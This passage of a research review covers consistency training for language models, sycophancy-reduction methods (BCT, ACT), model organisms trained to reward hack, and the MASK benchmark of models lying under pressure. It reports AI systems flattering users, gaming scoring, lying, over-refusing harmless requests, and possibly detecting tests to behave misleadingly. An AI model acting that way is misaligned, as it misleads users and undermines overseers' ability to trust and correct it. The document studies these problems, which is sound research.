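$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \ne i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} s(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

where $s$ is the similarity between two answers. An answer thus earns more if it resembles the answers to the other paraphrases. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with above-average rewards for their paraphrase more probable and the others less so.

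For example, suppose there are three paraphrases with two answers each, and $s$ is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise:

| Paraphrase | First answer | Reward | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ghent | 0.25 | Antwerp | 0.75 |
| 2 | Antwerp | 0.50 | Antwerp | 0.50 |
| 3 | Antwerp | 0.75 | Ghent | 0.25 |

Training would make Antwerp more probable under paraphrases 1 and 3. Paraphrase 2 provides no signal because both of its answers received the same reward.

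In practice, Hamman and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a machine-translation metric that scores shared words and phrases. To save computing time, they compared each answer with a sample of three others instead of all 20. BLEU is quick to compute, but it can give a low score to two answers that convey the same information in different words. They describe this as a problem to solve and suggest entailment-based rewards as one option.

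#### Did the answers become truer?

Con-RAG training raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA from 56% to 77%. The share of pairs of answers to paraphrased questions that agreed, as rated by a language model, rose from 77.8% to 91.3%. However, for short questions like these, Hamman and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching the correct answer, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that training for agreement alone makes answers more accurate.

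They separated the two rewards in an experiment with Qwen2.5 3B. The table combines the experiment's results with those for the untrained model. In the second results column, an answer counts as right if it contains the correct answer anywhere. The last two columns give the share of answer pairs that the judge considered consistent.

| Qwen2.5 3B on TriviaQA (%) | Exactly right | Contains the right answer | Consistent, own documents | Consistent, same documents |
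|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 | 87.5 |
| Agreement reward only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 |
| Accuracy reward only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| Both rewards | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 | 89.5 |

With the agreement reward alone, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by 9.5 points, but the share that contained it rose by only 1.0. Most of the gain in exact matches probably came from shorter or more standard phrasing, not better accuracy. Agreement improved by 6 points when each paraphrase retrieved its own documents, but hardly at all when all paraphrases used the same documents.

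The two rewards worked better together than either alone. Rewarding correct answers may keep the agreement reward from reinforcing wrong ones, while the paraphrases give the model more varied practice, as Hamman and colleagues suggest. But this comparison covers only one small model and one set of questions.

They also trained models on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that call for explanations, without using any correct answers. They added a small penalty for moving too far from the original model, to discourage the trained model from earning rewards with useless answers. Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and the share of its answers that a judge considered factually correct rose from 74% to 78%.

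Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy rose much more, from 38% to 58%. But the untrained Qwen scored 52% when Hamman and colleagues let it sample its answers with moderate randomness instead of always choosing the most probable word, so much of the 20-point gain may reflect an unusually low starting score. There is only weak evidence that agreement alone improved these explanations, though agreement didn't seem to make them worse.

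### Learning from the majority answer

The most common answer was wrong in the Con-RAG example, but Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) base their method in *Flip-Flop Consistency* on the expectation that the most common answer is usually right. They cite earlier work that found correct answers to be more stable across wordings than errors.

Some arithmetic shows when this helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model has a 60% chance of being right under each of five wordings, independently of the others. The majority answer is then right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. A vote amplifies whichever tendency a model already has. (A model's answers to paraphrases are not really independent, so the actual effect should be smaller.)

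The method, also called F²C, trains on the majority answer in three steps:

1. The model answers a question under several prompt templates, between 4 and 15 depending on the dataset. If no answer wins more than half of the votes, the method skips the question.
2. Training makes the majority answer more probable under every template, as if it were the correct label.
3. The templates that gave the majority answer most confidently form a reference group. Training pulls the other templates' probability distributions towards the group's average, and the members of the group towards one another.

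If $S$ is the set of templates outside the reference group, $q_v$ is the model's distribution for template $v$, and $\bar q$ is the group's average, the part of the loss that pulls in the others is

$$w\,\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{v \in S} D(q_v \,\|\, \bar q)$$

The weight $w$ increases with the difference in confidence between the two sets. An earlier method, swarm distillation, pulled all templates towards their common average, including those that produced unusual answers.

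Hejabi and colleagues tested F²C on 11 sets of classification questions. On average, F²C raised Qwen2.5 3B's agreement by 11.6 points and its F1 by 8.9, while swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by 1.4. The majority label accounted for most of these gains, since using step 2 without step 3 raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4.

| Qwen2.5 3B, before → after F²C | Agreement (%) | F1 (%) |
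|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? (ANLI, round 1) | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| Which continuation fits? (HellaSwag) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| Does one text follow from another? (CB) | 46.7 → 50.3 | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? (WiC) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

In the first two rows, training without correct labels made the model more consistent and considerably more accurate. In the last three rows, agreement rose while F1 stayed roughly the same or fell. These were also the three datasets on which the majority answers were least reliable before training. Similarly, Llama 3.2 3B's agreement on WiC rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4% to 29.8%.

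So a vote that uses no labels can improve accuracy, but a tester needs some labelled examples to find out whether it will. Like Elazar and colleagues, Hejabi and colleagues also used labels to choose the final version of each model.

The training carried over to other tasks. Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other ten, which gave 80 combinations. F1 improved in 74 of them and agreement in 64. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers had excluded CB, WSC and WiC as training sets after the poor results in the first experiment.

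BERT's activations had grouped sentences mostly by wording rather than by fact. F²C training made Qwen's activations for different templates of the same question more similar on ten of the 11 datasets. Activations for different labels remained as distinct as before, at least on the datasets where Hejabi and colleagues could check, so the model hadn't just begun to treat all questions alike.

These experiments don't test factual recall directly, because the answers come from short lists of labels and the tasks mostly require reading or common sense. A majority vote may work less well for obscure facts, where a model might give the same plausible but wrong answer under most wordings. Hejabi and colleagues also didn't test calibration or abstention.

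### Practicing on difficult paraphrases

Training can also teach a model the correct answer under many wordings without comparing its answers with each other. Yu and colleagues did this with the paraphrases from *Hallucination-R1*. The model that wrote those paraphrases had been rewarded for disrupting agreement between answers, the opposite of what Con-RAG rewards.

They generated such paraphrases for SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, paired each paraphrase with the correct answer, and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on these pairs. They then tested the fine-tuned model on other questions, with up to eight paraphrases of each. The table shows results for paraphrases by Hallucination-R1 and by the original Qwen3 8B, which tends to stay close to a question's original wording.

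| Qwen3 8B, before → after fine-tuning (%) | Average over paraphrases | Right under every paraphrase | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, by Hallucination-R1 | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions, by Qwen3 8B | 24.5 → 27.4 | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 |
| PopQA, by Hallucination-R1 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA, by Qwen3 8B | 17.1 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 12.9 | 24.5 → 23.0 |

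The model's answers became both more accurate and more consistent, as one would expect from training on correct answers. It answered correctly under every paraphrase much more often, even on PopQA, which it hadn't trained on, and with paraphrases from a different model. But the share of questions it answered correctly at least once fell in every row.

Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning stabilized existing knowledge and added little new knowledge. The fall in the last column is harder to interpret. Greater stability alone would lower this figure by leaving fewer chances for a lucky guess, but the model may also have lost access to some facts it could previously recall under a favorable wording.

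Yu and colleagues didn't remove questions whose answers the model had never learned, and Qwen3 8B answered only about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions paraphrases correctly before training. Many of the training examples may therefore have taught it facts it didn't know, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, learning such facts made a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Yu and colleagues also compared the trained model only with the original, so their results don't show whether training on deliberately difficult paraphrases works better than training on ordinary ones with the same answers.

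### One objective for many kinds of consistency

Pres and colleagues propose a single objective that covers most of these methods. Ordinary training scores each output separately. An answer of "Antwerp" to one question and "Ghent" to its paraphrase would receive two separate scores, and neither would depend on whether the answers agree. They therefore define a function $\phi$ that scores several inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ together:

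$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbf{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1$$

$R$ is a relation between the inputs, and $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The score is 0 if the outputs satisfy the rule and −1 if they violate it. For paraphrases, $R$ holds when the questions have the same meaning, and $S$ holds when the answers do. The same formula applies when two prompts differ only in what the user seems to believe.

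One way to train with this score is to add it to an ordinary objective $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})]$$

Elazar and colleagues' loss has this general form, with masked-word prediction as the ordinary part. A designer can also enforce a rule strictly by discarding outputs that break it whenever the model runs, or fine-tune the model on outputs that follow it, as in generator-validator training.

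The relations between statements need careful definition. Pres and colleagues' rule that contradictory statements should receive contradictory verdicts works for a statement and its negation. But "Velden died in Antwerp" and "Velden died in Bruges" also contradict each other, and both are false. A model that correctly rejects both would score −1. For such pairs, the rule should penalize a model only if it accepts both statements.

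#### The pressure towards certainty

Comparing sampled answers has a side effect that Elazar and colleagues' loss doesn't. Return to the two wordings under which BERT gave Ghent probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. If a model sampled its answers from these distributions, they would match with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$$

so the expected value of $\phi$ would be −0.56. If both distributions were 0.8 and 0.2, the KL loss would be zero, but the answers would still differ 32% of the time and the expected $\phi$ would be −0.32. Only a model that always gives the same answer reaches zero.

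Maximizing this score therefore pushes a model towards certainty, even when the evidence doesn't justify it. Con-RAG's reward should have a similar effect, because it also compares sampled answers. When the evidence doesn't support a confident answer, the training could make the model's calibration worse. It could also make errors harder to detect with semantic entropy. A model that used to answer Antwerp seven times out of ten might now do so every time, and its samples would no longer show any uncertainty.

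Pres and colleagues' framework can include calibration. In their version, a model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly and is scored on how close the estimate is to its actual success rate over many attempts. They note that the model can't compute that rate by itself, because someone has to supply the right answers.

#### The case for the objective, and objections to it

Pres and colleagues argue that researchers have nearly run out of easily collected text, while models still contradict themselves and respond to irrelevant changes in a prompt. Relations between answers would provide more training signals, often without an answer key. A shared objective would also let researchers use the same tools for problems they now treat separately. Pres and colleagues hope that training models on some kinds of consistency will make them more consistent in general, much as models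 trained to follow some instructions learn to follow others.

The experiments so far only partly support this hope. BERT's gains carried over from three relations to 25 others but not to SQuAD, and Qwen's carried over from one dataset to most of the rest. None of the experiments tested whether training on paraphrases also reduces contradictions between different facts.

Pres and colleagues discuss the objection that the framework only moves the difficulty, because someone must now specify which inputs are related and how. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a consistent answer, and that language models can do much of this judging. This seems right for paraphrases of short questions, although even there Yu and colleagues list errors by their automatic judges as a limitation.

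A model can also satisfy a consistency rule uselessly, for instance by answering "I don't know" to every question, which would earn a perfect $\phi$. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model may drift from its original behavior. BERT's collapse without the masked-word loss supports this advice. Pres and colleagues leave open how much consistency might reduce accuracy on tasks where answers should depend on context.

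Another objection is that in machine learning, general methods with more data have often overtaken models with hand-built structure. Pres and colleagues answer that their proposal constrains only a model's outputs, not its architecture. That avoids one drawback of the older methods, but someone still has to choose the relations by hand, and larger models may become more consistent without these constraints. LLaMA's consistency improved only slowly as the model grew, though GPT-5 is much more stable than BERT was.

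The last objections Pres and colleagues consider concern safety. If people judge whether a model's explanations match its behavior, training may reward explanations that merely sound plausible. Strong pressure to behave consistently in every situation might also encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself. Such a model could detect when someone is testing it and behave in a consistent but misleading way. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behavior doesn't guarantee honesty, but they expect more consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a deception would have to hold up across many related questions. However, training for consistency could also teach a model to repeat a false answer without the contradictions that would have exposed it.

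## Training models to ignore misleading prompts, and the side effects

Consistency training on paraphrases teaches a model to give the same answer when a question is worded differently. A prompt can also include something that changes neither the question nor the right answer, such as the user's opinion. For example, a model might answer "Ghent" when asked where Marta Velden died, but switch to "Antwerp" when the user adds "I'm fairly sure it was Antwerp". Researchers call this sycophancy, a shift in the answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Several training methods try to correct it by using the model's answer to the plain question as the training target for the prompt that includes the opinion.

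### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of free-form writing task and found all five consistently sycophantic. They then looked for a cause in human preference data, the comparisons of responses used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the preference models trained to predict their choices sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one. Training a model to score well with a preference model can therefore make it less truthful, and this happened in some of their tests.

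More recent measurements also point to post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints from five model families, saved at different stages between pretraining and release. Base models largely stuck to their stated answers when the user objected, but every post-trained model sometimes gave in. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

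Sycophancy rates from different studies are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that researchers don't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. The training experiments below mostly use a narrow measure, how often a model accepts a wrong answer that the prompt suggests.

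### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore such suggestions. Their method, BCT, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question without any misleading cue. In half of the training examples, it writes out its reasoning first.
2. A program adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
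3. Fine-tuning makes the model's original answer more probable in response to the prompt with the cue.

If $y$ is the answer to the clean prompt and $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the prompt with the cue, the loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{cue}}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The method does not require labeled correct answers. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes correct. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid the suggested option instead of ignoring the suggestion.

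They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks a certain wrong option when the prompt contains a cue. If a model picks that option 15% of the time without a cue and 38% of the time with one, its rate is 23 percentage points. They trained only on prompts in which a user suggests an answer, then tested nine kinds of cue on question sets not used in training. They also further trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without cues.

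| Cue (biased reasoning rate, %) | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly solved example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
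| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT almost eliminated the effect of users' suggestions, and part of the improvement carried over to most other cues. It did little against wrong arguments, possibly because the model copied their steps instead of just adopting their conclusion. It didn't help with the order of options, where the prompt contains no misleading text to ignore. When Chua and colleagues trained with a single wording of the suggestion instead of varied ones, the average reduction in the other cues' effect fell from 37% to 20%.

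When GPT-3.5 followed a user's suggestion, it mentioned the suggestion in its written reasoning in only 4% of the cases checked, so a reader would often have missed the influence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, 27.2% of its responses gave logically coherent reasoning for the biased answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced this to 15.1%, and nobody had to find the flaws in the reasoning.

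### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to make the model process a question as if the misleading cue weren't there. They first tested the idea without training, on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. While the model processed a prompt with a cue, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. This raised the share of questions on which it avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in only one layer raised the share to 65%.

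Activation consistency training, or ACT, builds this effect into the model's parameters. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the activations at token $t$ after layer $l$, with $h^{0}_{t,l}$ for the model before training. ACT minimizes the average of

$$\lVert h_{t,l}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", the shared part includes the question but not the user's opinion. ACT uses only the prompts, so the model never practises writing an answer.

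Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on five Google models. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model (%) | Avoided suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
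| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points, mostly without lowering accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already the least sycophantic of the five models. It gained about 3 points with BCT, while with ACT its gain was within the margin of error and its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. Both methods also made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. BCT was more effective at this but sometimes made models refuse more harmless requests.

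ACT and BCT seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart even though it made the answers agree. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two methods that match other internal quantities, and found that both produced corrections similar to ACT's and unlike BCT's.

Training can also teach a model to ignore useful information. Gautam and colleagues gave models harmless biographical facts about a person, which can gradually lead a model to adopt that person's identity. BCT and one of the new internal methods stopped this, but the internal method also left the model unable to use biographical information constructively. After repeated rejections of its answers, Gemma 3 27B tended to produce text resembling frustration. BCT eliminated this, while ACT and both new methods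 made it slightly worse.

### Why the answers should come from the current model

Developers could instead fine-tune on a fixed set of good answers, but Irpan and colleagues describe two problems with this. The developer's guidelines may change, so the old answers teach an outdated policy. The answers may also come from a weaker model and teach the new one to perform worse. BCT avoids both problems by having the current model write new answers to the clean prompts before training.

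Training a model on stale answers, written by an older model, can seriously harm it. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier BCT study, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. It also became more sycophantic than it was before training. The loss was much smaller in another experiment, where training on answers from the preceding generation of Google models left accuracy only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than training on fresh ones.

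Even fresh answers are fixed once training begins. The model learns to reproduce those fixed texts, which may encourage it to memorize the training cues, while its own responses to the cues change as it learns. In on-policy consistency training, introduced in May 2026, the model keeps generating new responses during training. The training signal for those responses comes from the same model given the contrasting prompt. For example, if the model agrees with the user that Velden died in Antwerp, the signal depends on how the model would treat that response without the user's remark.

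Across three model families, the on-policy method reduced the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers. It also largely avoided the losses of ability seen after ordinary fine-tuning, which included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. These results suggest that some side effects come from copying fixed answers rather than from the goal of consistency. The model's response to the clean prompt still guides the training, so the training can leave a false belief uncorrected.

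### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether consistency training can reinforce faults that a model already has. They created 108 "model organisms", models trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters each received four faults, with five training runs per fault, and two 70-billion-parameter models received each fault once. The faults were:

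- **Reward hacking**: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment**: giving harmful responses on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation**: judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance.
- **Sycophancy**: confirming a user's wrong answer to a greatest common divisor problem. The training used about 20 problems on which the user's answer was right.

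They then applied seven methods. BCT and ACT compare prompts with and without a cue. The other five use the model to generate answers to new prompts, select or revise those answers, and fine-tune the model on the results. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the smaller models showed each fault. The last row is a control in which the model was trained on its most probable answer, without any selection.

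| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Generate answers in three ways, let another model choose | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Have the model revise its draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
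| Have the model score its own answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

With the 70B models included, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%. Spurious correlation fell in half of the runs, as it would by chance.

Model size may change these effects. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. The evidence for a size effect is weak because so few models were tested.

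The overall average rise in sycophancy of 4.2 points comes mostly from one model. Across the five selection and revision methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the post-trained version. The average rise in the other three models was therefore less than one point. Sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, but it didn't necessarily rise in the other 75%, because those include any runs with no change.

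### When selection strengthens a fault

Africa and Mani derive a condition under which choosing among answers makes a fault more common. Suppose a method samples $k$ answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If $\eta$ rises with the score, selection makes the fault at least as common, and a larger $k$ can only strengthen the effect. The opposite holds if $\eta$ falls with the score.

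For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 80% of the high-scoring answers but only 40% of the low-scoring ones agree with the user's mistake. A single random answer agrees 60% of the time. With three answers, at least one has a high score with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, so the chosen answer agrees with probability

$$0.875 \times 0.8 + 0.125 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

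Training on the chosen answers would then push the model towards more agreement.

In the experiments, though, the score usually predicted little, with the rate of faults mostly varying by less than 10 points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. For reward hacking, training on one unselected answer worked about as well as choosing from up to 16. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the change to distribution shift, the difference between the answers used for training and those the model would normally give. They define this shift as the average of $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ over prompts, where $Q$ is the distribution of training answers, $P$ is the model's own distribution, and $D$ is the KL divergence also used in Elazar and colleagues' consistency loss.

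Their evidence for this is indirect. Replacing some of the training answers with answers from a small model that had not learned to reward hack reduced reward hacking further, but using answers from a stronger 70B model weakened the effect, so the source of the answers mattered more than their quality. But reward hacking also fell considerably when the model was trained on a single random answer of its own, even though $Q$ should be close to $P$ in that case. The choice of training prompts may also have contributed, and Africa and Mani acknowledge that there is still no complete causal explanation.

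They suspect that selection and revision do contribute to sycophancy, because the control didn't increase it. This is hard to reconcile with the weak link between scores and faults. The direct comparison is also statistically weak, since only one of the methods was clearly worse than the control.

They also suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training answers from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This fits their suggestion, but two kinds of fault are too few to establish a general rule.

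### Why did sycophancy fall in some studies and rise in another?

Chua et al. and Irpan et al. used the model's answer to the prompt without the user's opinion as the reference. The five selection and revision methods use answers to the unmodified prompt, so they don't train the model to give the same answer with and without the opinion. There is therefore little reason to expect them to reduce sycophancy.

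BCT and ACT do make that comparison, yet Africa and Mani found that they also increased sycophancy. They attribute this to their starting models, which were already sycophantic on 77.6% of test questions on average, whereas earlier researchers began with ordinary assistants whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound. If a model's answers to clean prompts are sycophantic, training copies the sycophancy to the other prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the same danger and kept only the prompts on which the model already behaved well.

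This explanation doesn't fully fit the sycophancy experiment. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The model may get this wrong, but the prompt gives no user's answer for it to agree with. The prompt with the cue also rewords the question instead of only adding an opinion to it, which makes the two prompts harder to match.

The models may also have become more sycophantic because they lost ability. Africa and Mani's models scored an average of 26% on MMLU after BCT and 28% after ACT, where guessing gets about 25%. The other methods left average scores of 52–53%, although the paper's results for individual models don't match these averages. A model that can no longer work out the answer may accept the user's more easily. The increase in sycophancy was statistically significant for ACT, where only 2 of 20 runs showed a decrease, but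 not for BCT.

Africa and Mani's results are consistent with the improvements in ordinary assistants, but show that those improvements depend on the starting model and on how researchers build the training pairs. Africa and Mani also found that compliance with harmful requests increased in nearly all runs, though it remained low. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for new faults afterwards.

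Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so the reported sycophancy scores don't measure how a model responds when the user is right. If a model answers "Antwerp" when the prompt contains no suggestion, BCT trains it to answer "Antwerp" even when the user correctly suggests Ghent. A model that had learned to reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones would still have scored well.

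## Separating honest mistakes from lies

A chatbot that falsely answers that Marta Velden died in Antwerp is dishonest only if it believes the answer is false. A test of honesty therefore has to estimate what the chatbot believes, which knowledge probes can help do. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a large test on this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact neutrally, pressure it to assert something else, and compare the answers.

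### How MASK reaches a verdict

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of which Ren and colleagues keep private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with one open value, which is either a number or a yes or no. The test has four steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false. People wrote these prompts by hand.
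2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. If it is a yes-or-no proposition, two more questions ask about related details.
3. A second language model, the judge, works out which value each response commits to, if any. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
4. A program compares the values.

Let $B$ be the value in the neutral answers, $S$ the value under pressure and $T$ the truth. The model lies if $S \neq B$ and is inaccurate if $B \neq T$.

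In an invented example, the proposition is that Velden died in Ghent. In the pressure prompt, the model answers press inquiries for an Antwerp museum that advertises its building as the house where she died, and a journalist asks whether she really died in Ghent. The neutral prompts contain the same question without the museum, and the related questions might include which city registered her death.

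| Neutral answers | Answer to the journalist | Verdict | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say Ghent | She died in Ghent | Honest | Yes |
| All say Ghent | She died in Antwerp | Lie | Yes |
| All say Antwerp | She died in Antwerp | Honest | No |
| All say Ghent | "Accounts of her last days differ" | Evasive | Yes |
| Some say Ghent, some Antwerp | Any answer | No belief | – |

The answer to the journalist is the same in the second and third rows, but only the second is a lie. In the last row, MASK uses consistency to test whether the model has a belief, which the early probes didn't do. If a model's neutral answers disagree, it has no belief to contradict, so MASK never counts its answer as a lie.

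Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend someone to accept the statement as true. MASK doesn't test for this intent. Its prompts instead describe situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, such as a press statement or a grant proposal. They excluded obvious fiction, as well as prompts that claim to present new evidence, since such prompts might change the model's belief. They checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4%, so small differences between models mean little.

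### Larger models were more accurate but no more honest

Ren and colleagues' main score is the share of examples on which a model does not lie. The last column below instead shows honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies combined.

| Model (%) | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy | Honest, if it took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 | 64 |
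| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 66.0 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9 | 15.4 | 68.7 | 20.8 | 51 |

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the main honesty score fell (−0.60). But Qwen2.5 0.5B lied less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly because it had no stable belief or took no position. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples without a belief, the negative correlation between computation and honesty weakened. It disappeared under a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The results are good evidence that scale alone hadn't made models more honest, but much weaker evidence that it had made them less honest.

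Evasion raises a similar problem. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* suggested leaving evasive answers out of the score, since they are neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a model that always evades should count as never lying, because MASK measures only outright falsehoods. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but a model can then score high without telling people the truth.

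A system prompt asking for honest and truthful responses improved the score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B.

### Results from 2026

Honesty scores now vary widely between models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Meta's coding model a score of around 45%, similar to most of the models it was compared with, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 88.3%. Scores fell when the evaluators judged only the final response, without the written reasoning. Presumably some models stated the truth while reasoning but left it out of the final response, which is all that many users read.

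*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes another study that followed MASK's method, in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. Neither greater size nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty. The 83% figure appears to count models rather than answers, so it isn't comparable with the rates of lying above.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods that change a model's activations raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on well-known facts and on facts given in the prompt, and smaller on made-up statistics. Ren and colleagues had found that this model lied on 44.9% of examples and was explicitly honest on 24.7%. The starting score of 53.6% is close to the 55.1% of examples without a lie, which suggests that the score counts evasions as well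 as honest answers. If so, some of the improvement may come from answers that avoid the question.

It is also unclear how well MASK scores predict deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a social game as the "imposter", a role that requires deceiving other players, and found no statistically significant relationship. This is weak evidence for or against MASK, because the sample is small and the game is very different from answering a single question.

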